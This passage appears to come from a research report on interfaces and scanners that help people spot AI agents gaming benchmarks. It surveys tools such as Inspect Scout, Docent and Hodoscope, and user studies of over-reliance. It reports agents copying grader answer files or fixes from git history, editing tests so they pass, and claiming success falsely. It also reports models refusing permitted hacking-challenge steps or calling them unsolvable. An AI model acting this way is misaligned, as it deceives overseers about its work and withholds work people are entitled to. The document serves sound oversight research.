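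The testing setup can matter as much as the questions. Anthropic reported 65% for a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, while Epoch AI measured about 55% over 16 runs and attributed the difference to evaluation settings. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* explains that choices at each stage of testing can change the result. Epoch AI's benchmarking site therefore shows where each outside score came from and, for most of its own, links to a full record of the run. Visitors have to pass a test that blocks automated programs before they can read these records, because the questions could otherwise end up in training data. Agents with web access could also find answers there, so a page that shows reviewers its evidence has to avoid leaking the answers.

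Leaderboards also remove entries, as Terminal-Bench did when harnesses had supplied the answers. Removal protects the ranking, but someone who saw the old score elsewhere may not learn what was wrong with it. A better display, proposed here, would keep the entry on the page but outside the ranking, with the reason, the date and, for fairness, whether the submitter disputes the decision.

Readers may also want to know who could influence a result or its publication. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol begins with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve it before publication. METR adds that the review did not change its conclusions. The FrontierMath page discloses that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to some of its problems. Neither fact shows that a score is wrong, but an interface can disclose each in one sentence.

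### Automatic warnings in online experiments

Companies that test changes to websites have used automatic validity warnings for years. In an A/B test, a company randomly shows each user one of two versions of a page and compares how the two groups behave. If it assigns half the users to each version but the data contain far more users of one, the test has a sample ratio mismatch, which means something went wrong with the assignment or the records.

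Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing* describes a test on the news site MSN that increased the number of rotating cards at the top of a page from 12 to 16. The team expected people to use the page more, but the results showed a decrease, along with a sample ratio mismatch warning. Some people used the larger set so much that a filter misclassified them as bots and deleted their data. After the team fixed this, the results showed an increase in use with 16 cards.

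The warning uses a chi-squared test, which calculates how likely a split at least this uneven would be if the assignment had worked. That probability depends on the number of users as well as the ratio. A split at least as uneven as 5,100 to 4,900 users would happen by chance about 5% of the time, but at 510,000 to 490,000, the same ratio would almost never happen by chance. Microsoft's platform raises the warning when the probability is below 0.0005 and withholds the experiment's results.

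Microsoft found a mismatch in about 6% of its tests. LinkedIn once found mismatches in about 10% of tests that analyzed only users who met some condition, such as reaching the checkout page. A talk published by VWO, which sells testing software, put the usual rate at 10–15% for teams new to such experiments. AB Tasty's *sample ratio mismatch* reports alerts on fewer than 1% of campaigns. AB Tasty, which also sells a testing product, offers the figure as evidence that its system isn't at fault. Small experiments also trigger fewer alerts because the mismatch check has less data, so the rates aren't directly comparable.

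At Microsoft's threshold, about 600 of 10,000 tests would trigger a warning, and at most about five of those warnings would be false alarms raised by chance. By comparison, a judge that wrongly flags 5% of honest runs would raise about 500 false alarms in 10,000 such runs.

Platforms differ in what they do after a warning. The retailer Zalando also withholds results until someone has investigated, according to sysdesign-wiki. Spotify's *sample ratio mismatch* describes a warning in the results view against interpreting the figures yet. Optimizely, another vendor, advises its customers not to overreact, because an imbalance doesn't always make an experiment useless. Withholding results seems justified when false alarms are this rare and a fault can reverse the conclusion. If a warning is often wrong, the interface should show it beside the score instead of withholding the score, or people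 will look for ways around it.

Mismatch checks work because engineers know the correct ratio before the experiment starts. Agent benchmarks also have a few results that are known in advance. An agent that does nothing should score zero, the reference solution should pass every task, and the original faulty code should fail. An interface could check all three whenever the benchmark changes and withhold new scores if any check fails. Developers already run checks like these on individual benchmarks, but using them to decide whether a dashboard may show a score is a proposal. Passing them wouldn't rule out gaming, because they wouldn't detect an agent that copied an existing fix.

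### The most useful warning for each common proxy

Most proxies have no built-in value to check against, so their warnings have to come from a second measurement. The table gives one warning for each proxy, based on a failure that researchers have measured. The evidence for the ratings, tickets and speed entries is weaker than for the test entries, because much of it comes from simulated customers.

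| Proxy | What it counts | How it fails | Most useful warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | Runs in which every test gives the expected result | The tests omit part of the goal, or the agent fits its code to them | The score on held-out tests, beside the score on visible ones |
| Success after retries | Tasks with at least one accepted attempt | Retrying collects false passes | The first-attempt score and the number of attempts allowed |
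| Public benchmark score | Share of the benchmark's tasks that the agent passes | The agent copies published answers or alters the grader | What the agent could reach, and the score with suspect passes counted as failures |
| Matching text or final state | Answers that contain the expected words, or a database in the expected state | Listing every possible answer, or doing nothing, can pass | The score of an agent that does nothing |
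| Accuracy of a trained model | Share of test examples that the model gets right | The model learns from the test examples, or the agent changes the scoring code | Whether training could read the test data, and whether a trusted program calculated the score |
| Model judge's score | How good another language model thinks the work is | The judge rewards formatting, confidence or a claim of success | The share of known failures that the judge passes |
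| User rating | How pleased the user is | The user doesn't notice an error, or likes a result that breaks the rules | The share of highly rated runs that failed a hand check |
| Agent's closing message | Tasks that the agent reports as done | The agent claims success after failing | "Not checked", until someone or something confirms the outcome |
| Resolved tickets | Conversations in which the customer confirms the answer or leaves | Customers give up, or believe a false promise | The share of cases reopened within a few weeks |
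| Speed | Time taken to finish a task | The agent skips required steps or interferes with the timer | The success rate without rule violations, and whether the agent could reach the timer |

A dashboard that shows several of these proxies together can make weak evidence look strong. If an agent falsely promises a refund, the closing message, the rating and the ticket count may all indicate success, but they depend on the same false claim. An interface could group proxies that rely on the same evidence and separate those that rely on other evidence, such as the company's payment records.

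## How can an interface lead reviewers to the runs that need checking?

When a warning beside a score alerts reviewers that some runs may be false passes, they still need to know which runs to open. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes tests that produce thousands of transcripts, far too many to read. Software can search them for a kind of gaming the reviewer already has in mind, or flag behavior that nobody thought to look for.

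### Which runs to open first

An interface can most easily guide reviewers with information the system already has, such as each run's score, length and error messages. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) suggests opening successful runs that took suspiciously few steps, because the agent may have found a shortcut, as o3 did when it copied the grader's answer file. Reviewers can also check runs where an agent solved a hard task after failing easier ones, and tasks where repeated attempts got very different scores. An interface can let reviewers sort the runs by each of these signals.

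Reviewers can cover more runs by reading only the start and end of some transcripts. The end is more useful for catching gaming, because agents in the BenchShield runs usually gamed the task late.

### Searching for a known kind of gaming

A scanner is a program that checks every transcript for a particular pattern, either by matching fixed text, such as an error message, or by asking a language model a question about the run. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* presents an open-source tool that AISI developed with Meridian Labs for building scanners. It includes scanners for refusals, failed commands and signs that an agent has recognized that it is being tested, and reviewers can write their own for gaming. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, the tool also reads transcripts from Claude Code, so a company could use it on everyday work as well as on benchmarks.

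Dubois and colleagues used Inspect Scout to find out why a model had done worse than expected on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. In some transcripts, the model declined steps it called too dangerous. A search for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed others, because models refuse in many ways. The researchers then had a language model sort the runs into four categories, from an earnest attempt to a persistent refusal. Its labels matched a researcher's 99% of the time. By comparing the labels, the researchers also found that their categories didn't cover agents that gave up by claiming the challenge was unsolvable, so they added this to their definition of an indirect refusal.

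Refusals are fairly easy to recognize, so this accuracy probably won't carry over to gaming, where model judges have had mixed results. "Cheating" is also harder to define. Docent, a tool from the research lab Transluce, can help users turn such a word into a written rubric. According to Transluce, the user types a rough description of the behavior. A language model then reads a sample of the transcripts, drafts a step-by-step procedure for judging them and asks about unclear cases. For example, it might ask whether an agent cheated if it read a published fix and then wrote a different one. The draft and the conversation appear side by side. When the user is satisfied, a model judge applies the rubric to the whole collection, and the user can filter for matches. If the judge gets some runs wrong, the user can label them and ask for a better rubric.

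The reviewer then needs to check each match. Transluce lets users require the judge to cite specific parts of the transcript, and Docent's web page turns these citations into links. Dubois and colleagues recommend citations for any scanner based on a language model, because such scanners sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript.

### Checking how the search was done

Transluce recommends a newer method for most users, in which a coding agent writes the whole analysis as a short program. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes query steps, which select and count runs, and reading steps, in which a language model reads them. The plan appears on a web page, where the user can inspect each step and, depending on the settings, approve the reading steps before they start.

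Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) explains that the steps need to be visible because a coding agent may misread the data or pick unrepresentative examples, and its final report won't reveal the mistake. In a demonstration on SWE-rebench, another benchmark of software fixes, Transluce found cases of cheating in about 15 minutes. The plan shows that the search covered 200 runs, all successful, so a reviewer can see that it would have missed any agent that tried to cheat and failed.

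Transluce's *Docent Agent* warns that each step of a Docent analysis can cite only the material it received directly. If one step summarizes each run and the next groups the summaries, the groups link to the summaries and not to the agents' actions. A reviewer has to follow a second link to reach the transcript, and one who stops at the summary could miss an error in it.

### How CAISI's reviewer scores a run

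CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how CAISI used its own system to find cheating on benchmarks such as Cybench and SWE-bench Verified. Three language models read each transcript with a rubric that lists the known ways to cheat on that benchmark, gives examples of what does and doesn't count, and includes an "other" category for anything new. For each category that applies, a model gives a confidence score from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. In its published results, CAISI counted detections with an average score of at least 5.

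An average can hide disagreement. Scores of 10, 2 and 2 average 4.7 and fall below the threshold, while three scores of 5 pass it, even though only the first set includes a score that indicates certainty. An interface should therefore show all three scores and let reviewers sort by how far apart they are. CAISI looked for runs where the models' scores disagreed, because these runs often revealed an unclear rule in the rubric.

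CAISI deliberately started with overzealous reviewers, using simple rules such as flagging every internet search or every successful solution that differed from the expected one. People then checked the results and narrowed the rubric. Starting broadly produces more false alarms but is less likely to miss a whole type of cheating. Transluce's *Search and clustering* similarly suggests that users start with "cases of cheating" if they don't know exactly what they are looking for, then refine the rubric after seeing some results.

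The models became significantly more reliable when CAISI gave them the intended solution. Without it, they often mistook a legitimate solution for a shortcut, especially on hacking challenges, where designers hide the secret string in many different ways. They also struggled to tell from the transcript whether the agent had passed, so CAISI added the result. Docent users may need to do the same. Transluce's *Reading steps* explains that the judge doesn't see a run's metadata by default, and that metadata could include the run's score.

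### Checking runs without a flag

A reviewer who reads only flagged runs learns how many are false alarms, but not how much gaming the scanner missed. Dubois and colleagues therefore recommend checking some unflagged runs too. Suppose a scanner flags 50 of 1,000 runs, and a reviewer reads 60 of the other 950, chosen at random. Even if none of the 60 involves gaming, up to about 45 of the 950 still could, at 95% confidence. An interface could show this upper limit beside the number of flags, so that reviewers don't mistake "50 flagged" for a complete count.

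The interface could also mix these unflagged runs into the reviewer's queue and hide the scanner's result until the reviewer has decided. Dubois and colleagues say that people who label runs to test a scanner should ideally not know its results. They also recommend repeating the test whenever the model changes, because two models may apply the same rubric differently.

### Searching for gaming that nobody has described

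A scanner's rubric can only describe problems that someone has thought of. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) showed Claude Opus 4.6 an action in which an agent used the command `git log` to find the published fix in a project's history. The model called it "a routine investigation step", but identified the problem immediately after they explained the exploit. This is one example, and programmers also use `git log` for ordinary work, but it illustrates why a general request to look for suspicious behavior may not be enough.

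The Hodoscope tool identifies actions that are unusually common in one group of runs, such as those by a particular model. A person then judges whether those actions count as gaming.

Hodoscope first splits each transcript into tool calls. A language model summarizes what each call did and why, leaving out project-specific names. For example, a command that prints lines 360 to 380 of a file becomes "Read a range of lines from a source file", followed by a likely reason. A second model turns each summary into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. Hodoscope then uses these lists to place every call on a flat map, where similar calls tend to appear close together.

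The next step is to estimate how densely each group's actions fill each part of the map. For a group g and a point p on the map, the density difference is

Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − (1 / (K − 1)) × Σ f_h(p)

where f_g(p) is the density of group g at that point, K is the number of groups, and the sum covers every group h other than g. In words, it is the group's own density minus the average density of the other groups. If one model has a density of 0.20 in some area and two others have 0.02 and 0.04, the difference for the first model is 0.20 − 0.03, or 0.17. The map shows positive differences in red and negative ones in blue. A reviewer can click on any point in a red area to read the original action.

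Hodoscope can also turn the map into a list of actions to review. After the first action, it favors actions that have a high density difference and are far from those already on the list. If it ignored distance, the list might start with twenty versions of the same command.

### What Hodoscope found in Commit0

Commit0 is a benchmark that removes most of the code from a real software project and has an agent write it again. Zhong and colleagues compared 15 models on it and saw a cluster of commands that read the project's history. This cluster was unusually prominent for MiniMax-M2.5, which had been copying the original code that was still in the history.

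The transcripts came from a public leaderboard run by OpenHands, which makes software for coding agents. *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index* (Neubig, 2026) reports the scores and running times before and after OpenHands removed the history.

| Model | Score before | Score after | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% | 376 s | 1,404 s |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 826 s | 2,947 s |
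| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% | 838 s | 1,079 s |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% | 1,411 s | 1,033 s |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% | 2,314 s | 2,921 s |

All of these scores are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that the benchmark had 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 went from eight passes to three, and each of the other models lost two. A loss of two could be chance for any one model, so the evidence that copying inflated the score is much stronger for MiniMax-M2.5. Sorting the runs by time would also have singled out MiniMax-M2.5, the fastest of the five before the repair, but not DeepSeek, which finished sooner after the repair than before it.

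The OpenHands leaderboard also has a column that links each result to a record of the agent's actions, so a reader who doubts a score can look at the runs behind it without asking OpenHands for the data.

### How much reading Hodoscope saves

Zhong and colleagues measured how many actions a reviewer would have to read to find the first clear case of gaming. They compared Hodoscope's reading list with a random order on Commit0, ImpossibleBench and the SWE-bench runs of IQuest-Coder-V1, the model that had copied fixes from project histories.

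| Runs | Position of first case, Hodoscope | Position of first case, random order | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 6 | 6 times |
| ImpossibleBench | 4 | 91 | 23 times |
| SWE-bench | 3 | 29 | About 10 times |

These savings apply only to finding the first case, partly because Hodoscope's list is meant to show different kinds of behavior. Among the first 20 actions on Commit0, the list contained an average of 5.6 cases, compared with 3.3 in the random order. A team that wants to count every gamed run would still need a scanner.

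The test also assumes that the reviewer recognizes gaming on sight. A program with fixed rules decided when the list had reached a real case, but a person might pass over `git log` as Claude did. In their own investigations, Zhong and colleagues made each discovery in less than ten minutes and at most 12 actions. But they built the tool and already knew about two of the three exploits, so a new user might take longer.

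Cost is less of an obstacle. Processing the 11,855 actions in the SWE-bench comparison cost about $35, and cheaper models gave similar results.

Hodoscope's main limitation is that it needs a comparison group. If every model on Commit0 had read the history equally often, the map would have shown nothing unusual. Both groups can come from the same model. For ImpossibleBench, Zhong and colleagues compared GPT-5's actions on the altered tasks with its actions on the originals. A company with only one agent could compare a new version with an old one, but it would miss any shortcut that both versions use. Hodoscope could also overlook a single serious incident, like the one that set off AISI's security alert, because rare behavior may not form a visible cluster. Many differences between groups are harmless, such as a preference for a different way of debugging.

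Once a reviewer has found a new kind of gaming, an automated scanner can check other runs for it. Zhong and colleagues tested this by adding six examples from Hodoscope to a model judge's instructions. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the examples raised the share of gaming that GPT-4.1 caught on ImpossibleBench from 36% to 44%. But they lowered GPT-5.4-mini's share from 86% to 58%, perhaps because it focused too much on the examples. CAISI, by contrast, found that examples helped its reviewers. It also included examples of acceptable behavior, which may explain the difference, but neither experiment tested this. It is safest to retest a rubric after adding examples, even good ones.

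### Interfaces for one agent's work

Someone who has asked an agent to do one job needs to know whether the work meets the request, and has no large collection of runs to search. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) shows several running agents as workers in a pixel-art office. Clicking on an agent opens a list of its actions, a timeline, its commands and its files.

AgentGUI also has an automatic manager, a language model that audits the agent's work. It splits the task into checkable criteria and judges each one separately, using evidence from the transcript and files. It then writes a report and either marks the task as solved or sends the agent back to continue. The separate verdicts are more useful to a reviewer than a single score because they show which part of the request still lacks evidence.

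The developers tested this manager on a task that required 15 files summarizing a simulated patient's records. After one audit, a small model's completion rate rose from 44% to 78%. But the grader checked only whether the files existed. An agent that filled them with wrong answers would have scored the same, so the test doesn't show that the manager can detect gaming.

*AgentClick* (Zhuang, Xing and Zhang, 2026) describes an interface that requests the user's approval before an agent takes an important step. The display depends on the type of work. An email appears as an editable draft and a plan as a series of cards. For code, the user sees the proposed command, an explanation, the affected files and the exact lines that would change. The user can open a whole file to see a change in context and approve one block of changes while rejecting another. A separate view of the agent's past actions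 highlights failed attempts and how the agent recovered from them.

AgentClick connects to an agent through written instructions that tell it when and how to submit its work for review. This makes the tool easy to add, but it works only if the agent follows the instructions. If an agent changed a test file without submitting the change, reviewers might not see it. To catch gaming, the list of changed files should come from the computer that hosts the agent.

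Developers have tested these tools in very different ways, and only AgentGUI's test measured how well outside users did with the interface.

| Tool | What it directs attention to | How its developers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Docent | Runs that match a written question | A demonstration on SWE-rebench |
| Inspect Scout | Runs or messages that match a scanner | A comparison of one scanner's labels with a researcher's |
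| CAISI's reviewer | Runs that may involve cheating | Use in CAISI's own audits, with people checking results |
| Hodoscope | Actions unusually common in one group | Reviews by its developers and simulated reading lists |
| AgentGUI | An agent's actions, files and unmet criteria | A study with eight users, and a separate test of the manager |
| AgentClick | Proposed changes that need approval | Three walkthroughs |

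Eight users answered questions about transcripts 38% faster with AgentGUI than with another dashboard, and their accuracy was 93% instead of 80%. But they were looking up facts, such as how long a step took, and were not asked to spot gaming.

### A review screen for "all tests pass"

This invented example combines several of these ideas. A company asks a coding agent to let customers download their invoices, including refunded ones, as a spreadsheet. Existing features must keep working, such as the rule that only an account's owner can see its invoices. The project has 210 tests. The agent adds two, changes one and finishes with the message "All 212 tests pass".

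The message is true, but the review screen first shows that 209 of the 210 original tests pass. Below that, it lists one changed test file and one new one, then checks each part of the request.

| Requirement | What the records show | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers can download invoices as a spreadsheet | A new test passes, but the agent wrote it | Tested by the agent | Message 52 |
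| The spreadsheet includes refunded invoices | No test uses a refunded invoice | Not tested | Message 37 |
| Only an account's owner can see its invoices | The agent changed a test to expect "allowed" instead of "refused", and the original test fails | Needs a decision | Message 44, original test result |
| Other existing features still work | The remaining 209 original tests pass | Tested | Original test result |

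The screen first shows facts that don't depend on the agent or a model judge. The host computer compares the files before and after the agent's work, then runs the original tests on a clean copy of the finished code. A reviewer would see that a test had changed even if the agent never mentioned it.

The list of requirements is less certain because a language model has to divide the request into parts and match each one to a test, much as AgentGUI's manager does. The screen should label the result as the model's interpretation and let the reviewer correct it. For the refund requirement, the system can also check directly by temporarily disabling the code that handles refunds. If all the tests still pass, none of them covers that code.

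Each link opens the relevant message with a few messages before and after it. At message 44, the agent might explain that the old test was out of date. It could be right, if the company wants its accountants to see invoices too. The screen therefore labels the run "Needs a decision" rather than "Cheating", and prompts the reviewer to decide whether to keep the old rule. It also shows the changed lines, because a model can flag the right run but describe it wrongly, as the Llama judge did in Kezendirane's experiment.

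If the model can't find a message that supports a claim, the row should show "No evidence found" and stay unticked. The agent's closing message can stay on the screen, but below the table, so that the reviewer reads it after seeing that an original test fails.

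## Do flags and clearer displays help reviewers judge correctly?

In controlled studies, people with a clearer display usually check an agent's work faster and feel surer of their verdicts, but they don't reliably catch more errors. None of these studies measured whether a warning beside a metric changes what reviewers accept.

### What people missed in Magentic-UI

Magentic-UI is a Microsoft Research interface for an agent that uses a web browser. It lists the agent's plan, each action and short summaries next to screenshots of the pages the agent saw. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of the interface, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

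In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once with this standard display. Among completed attempts, the result was wrong in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten searches for tuna recipes, and ten of twelve calculations of what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none reached the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the agent's log, which listed three added items, although the cart held only two.

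The second study tested three summaries of finished runs. A flowchart showed the agent's actions in order. A "citation" summary explained the answer in a few sentences, with underlined phrases that opened the supporting screenshots. A "specification" listed the requirements the answer had to meet, with ticks next to those completed. It also listed the agent's assumptions, such as that a family buying a museum membership would bring no guests.

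| Display | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

Each display was used with a different set of three tasks, so some of these differences may be due to task difficulty. Participants' explanations are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes the process easy to follow, but a step can be carried out badly even when the sequence is sensible.

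For the third study, the researchers added the specification to the standard display and linked each requirement to the relevant text and screenshots. A green tick meant that the agent had met the requirement, a yellow question mark meant that this was unknown, and a red cross meant that the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the standard display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong.

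| Measure | Standard display | New display | Effect size | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when participants caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when they missed an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The percentages in the first row correspond to 35 and 37 correct verdicts out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The two extra correct verdicts were on right answers, which people using the standard display had sometimes rejected. Participants who missed an error were more confident that the answer was right when they used the new display.

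### What the effect sizes mean

The effect size is Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the individual results. For confidence after a missed error, the difference is 1.18 points and the spread is about 1.34, which gives 0.88. A correction for small samples reduces this to about 0.85. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. A minus sign means only that the figure was lower with the new display.

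The study had only 12 participants, so its results are uncertain. The confidence interval for accuracy runs from a medium-sized loss to a large gain, so the study can't rule out a useful improvement. The interval for time includes zero, and the one for reviewers' confidence barely excludes it. The latter also appears to treat 22 verdicts as independent even though some came from the same person. As a rough guide, a study would need about 140 independent verdicts on wrong answers for each display, compared with 24 here, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in caught errors from 54% to 70%.

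The researchers also made the ticks and highlights by hand, whereas a real system would get some wrong. They based these marks on the agent's own account, so a requirement could have a green tick because the agent had wrongly reported meeting it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest such ticks may have contributed to the false confidence.

The errors in these studies were ordinary mistakes, such as an estimated price, not gaming. Gaming may be easier to spot if the agent changed a test file, or harder if it made up results that fit the request.

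### Similar results with web pages and spreadsheets

Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, tested a tool that picks out the web pages an agent relied on, reopens each one with the agent's filters and search terms in place, and highlights the evidence in red. Fourteen participants each checked eight answers, four of them wrong, and corrected any they thought needed it. Half the time they instead used a plainer display with links to the agent's sources. Both displays included the full list of the agent's actions.

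Participants submitted the right answer in 46 of 56 cases with HANSEL and 42 of 56 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. When the agent had been wrong, they did so in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without it. With HANSEL, the average time on correctly completed tasks fell from 168 to 130 seconds, and confidence rose from 4.82 to 6.05 on a seven-point scale. Some participants mainly checked that the agent had taken the expected steps, without examining whether it had done them correctly.

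*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent, PISTA, that involves people earlier by pausing whenever it changes data or makes a decision that affects later steps. At each pause, it shows the formula, the cells the formula uses and an explanation, and the user can ask a question or correct only that step. The comparison agent made all its changes at once and wrote a summary.

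Sixteen participants did one task with PISTA and one with a comparison agent. They met 53% of the requirements with PISTA and 50% with the other agent. They found 2.12 problems per session with PISTA and 1.75 without it, but that count includes problems the tool pointed out, and the paper reports no significant difference. PISTA did help people understand the work. Their explanations of what the agent had done contained about 50% more relevant points. Participants also typed fewer prompts with PISTA, but it's unclear how many fewer, because the paper gives PISTA's average as 3.18 in one place and 2.19 in another, against 4.00 for the comparison agent.

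Participants trusted PISTA more than the comparison agent, and one reported feeling less need to be thorough as a result. Sabouri and colleagues conclude that good oversight requires taking part in an agent's decisions, rather than better review afterwards. Their experiment can't show this, because the comparison agent offered only a summary. A fairer test would compare PISTA with a well-designed review screen.

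### Over-reliance on a machine's verdict

People over-rely on a machine when they accept its wrong output and do worse than they would have alone. Flags are machine output too, so reviewers can over-rely on them, either by rejecting good work because it is flagged or by approving gamed work because it is not.

In the largest of these experiments, reported in *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check facts in sentences written by Google's Gemini. One group worked alone, and nine groups saw different parts of an AI assistant's output. Groups averaged 72 people. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence and was right only about 60% of the time.

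When the assistant was right, people who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were correct 86% of the time, compared with 71% for people working alone. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people working alone, which roughly cancelled out the gain. The interface's general warning that the verdict could be incorrect did not prevent over-reliance.

Showing only search results and quotations from web pages worked better. Raters' accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% when the assistant was right and didn't fall when it was wrong. The equivalent for a gaming flag would be to show the changed lines of a test file without the word "cheating". But in a later round, after the raters had gained practice, the quotations no longer helped, and the full output with a verdict and a confidence score made raters less accurate than they were working alone. A company that tests a display only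 on new reviewers could miss this change.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that one form of AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had answered correctly, but did not significantly improve it on questions the model had got wrong.

### Checking takes time and the right test

People also accept wrong work because checking it is slow. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people use a coding agent to write short Python functions. Some of the agent's code contained a hidden defect but passed the automatic checks. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

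In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond the required automatic checks, but it was often too general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its own code. In one task, the agent's billing function ignored refunds. Testing a cancelled charge would not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that could expose the defect, but in five of those they didn't recognize what it meant.

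A reviewer therefore needs to know which check would expose the fault. A row such as "No test uses a refunded invoice" could help more than a general warning to be careful, though Dissanayake and colleagues did not test such a row.

Participants were also more alert after an obvious failure, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the hidden defect. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it is weak evidence. If the pattern holds, a flag on one run would do little to keep a reviewer alert two runs later.

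### What permission prompts show about warning fatigue

Warning fatigue means people pay less attention to warnings as they see more of them. Coding agents produce many warnings because they often ask permission before running a command or changing a file. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that the user's review played a part in 105. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect on the user's files clear. These reports can't show how often automatic approval causes harm, because they leave out sessions where nothing went wrong.

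Software workers in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time, so a record of approvals doesn't show that anyone examined the actions. Fatigue may not fully explain automatic approval. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites security research on declining attention to repeated warnings, but it also cites Claude Code usage data in which experienced users switched on automatic approval more often and interrupted the agent more often. Some of them may be choosing when to review its actions.

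*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that running Claude Code in a sandbox, which limits what the agent can reach, cut prompts by 84%. The reduction depends on setting up the sandbox correctly, and the figure doesn't show whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

The same approach could reduce the number of flags for gaming. SWE-bench Verified restores edited test files before grading, which can spare a reviewer from having to decide about each edit. For changes that need a decision, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing all its changes together. In interviews with 17 developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) found that some also set limits before the agent starts.

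### How many flags would be right?

A detector can catch most gamed runs even if most of its flags are wrong. Suppose one catches 80% of gamed runs and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 runs.

| | 10% of runs gamed | 1% of runs gamed |
|---|---|---|
| Gamed runs | 100 | 10 |
| Gamed runs with a flag | 80 | 8 |
| Honest runs with a flag | 90 | 99 |
| Share of flags that are right | 47% | 7.5% |
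| Gamed runs among those without a flag | 20 of 830 | 2 of 893 |

In general, if p is the share of runs that involve gaming, d the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of honest runs it flags, then

share of flags that are right = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

When gaming is rare, even a detector with a low false-positive rate can raise more false alarms than correct flags, because most of the runs it checks are honest. Gaming rates differ widely between models and tasks, so a detector that works well on one benchmark could give reviewers mostly false alarms on another.

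If the detector flags runs only above a higher score, reviewers have fewer false alarms to check, but more gamed runs go unflagged. Suppose a stricter threshold catches only 50% of gamed runs but flags just 1% of honest ones. If 1% of runs involve gaming, about 15 of 1,000 runs get a flag, and a third of those flags are right. At 15 minutes per check, a reviewer needs under four hours instead of about 27. But the detector now misses five of the ten gamed runs, up from two.

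Whether the longer search is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed case would do. When 7.5% of flags are right, a reviewer spends an average of 200 minutes checking flags for each gamed run correctly flagged. If the reviewer recognizes only about half of those runs, much as participants did with wrong answers in Magentic-UI, the time doubles to 400 minutes per gamed run caught. That could be reasonable for software that handles payments but excessive for a script that will be used once.

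An interface could use two thresholds. Runs that meet the stricter one would interrupt a reviewer, while runs that meet only the looser one would move up a queue to be reviewed when there is time. This design follows from the arithmetic, but none of these studies tested it.

### What a flag should tell the reviewer

At the looser threshold, with 1% of runs gamed, a flag reading "Cheating detected" would be wrong more than nine times out of ten. A more accurate flag would read "The agent changed a test file. About 1 in 13 flags like this turned out to be gaming." The reviewer can check the flag's first sentence, and the figure in the second would come from recent hand checks of similar work.

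A detector's raw score can't replace those checks. For example, the monitor that Kezendirane tested gives each run a suspicion score from 0 to 1, but nobody has calibrated the scores, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean an 80% chance of gaming.

Accurate figures might not be enough for reviewers to judge correctly, either. The confidence scores in Jain and colleagues' study were fairly well calibrated, but people still over-relied on the assistant when they saw a verdict and a score together. The suggested wording is more honest than "Cheating detected", but it also needs testing with real reviewers.

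Runs without a flag should also be labeled "No flag raised" rather than "Verified", because some of them are still gamed. In the example where 10% of runs involve gaming, this is true of 20 of the 830 runs without a flag.

### Which design choices have evidence behind them

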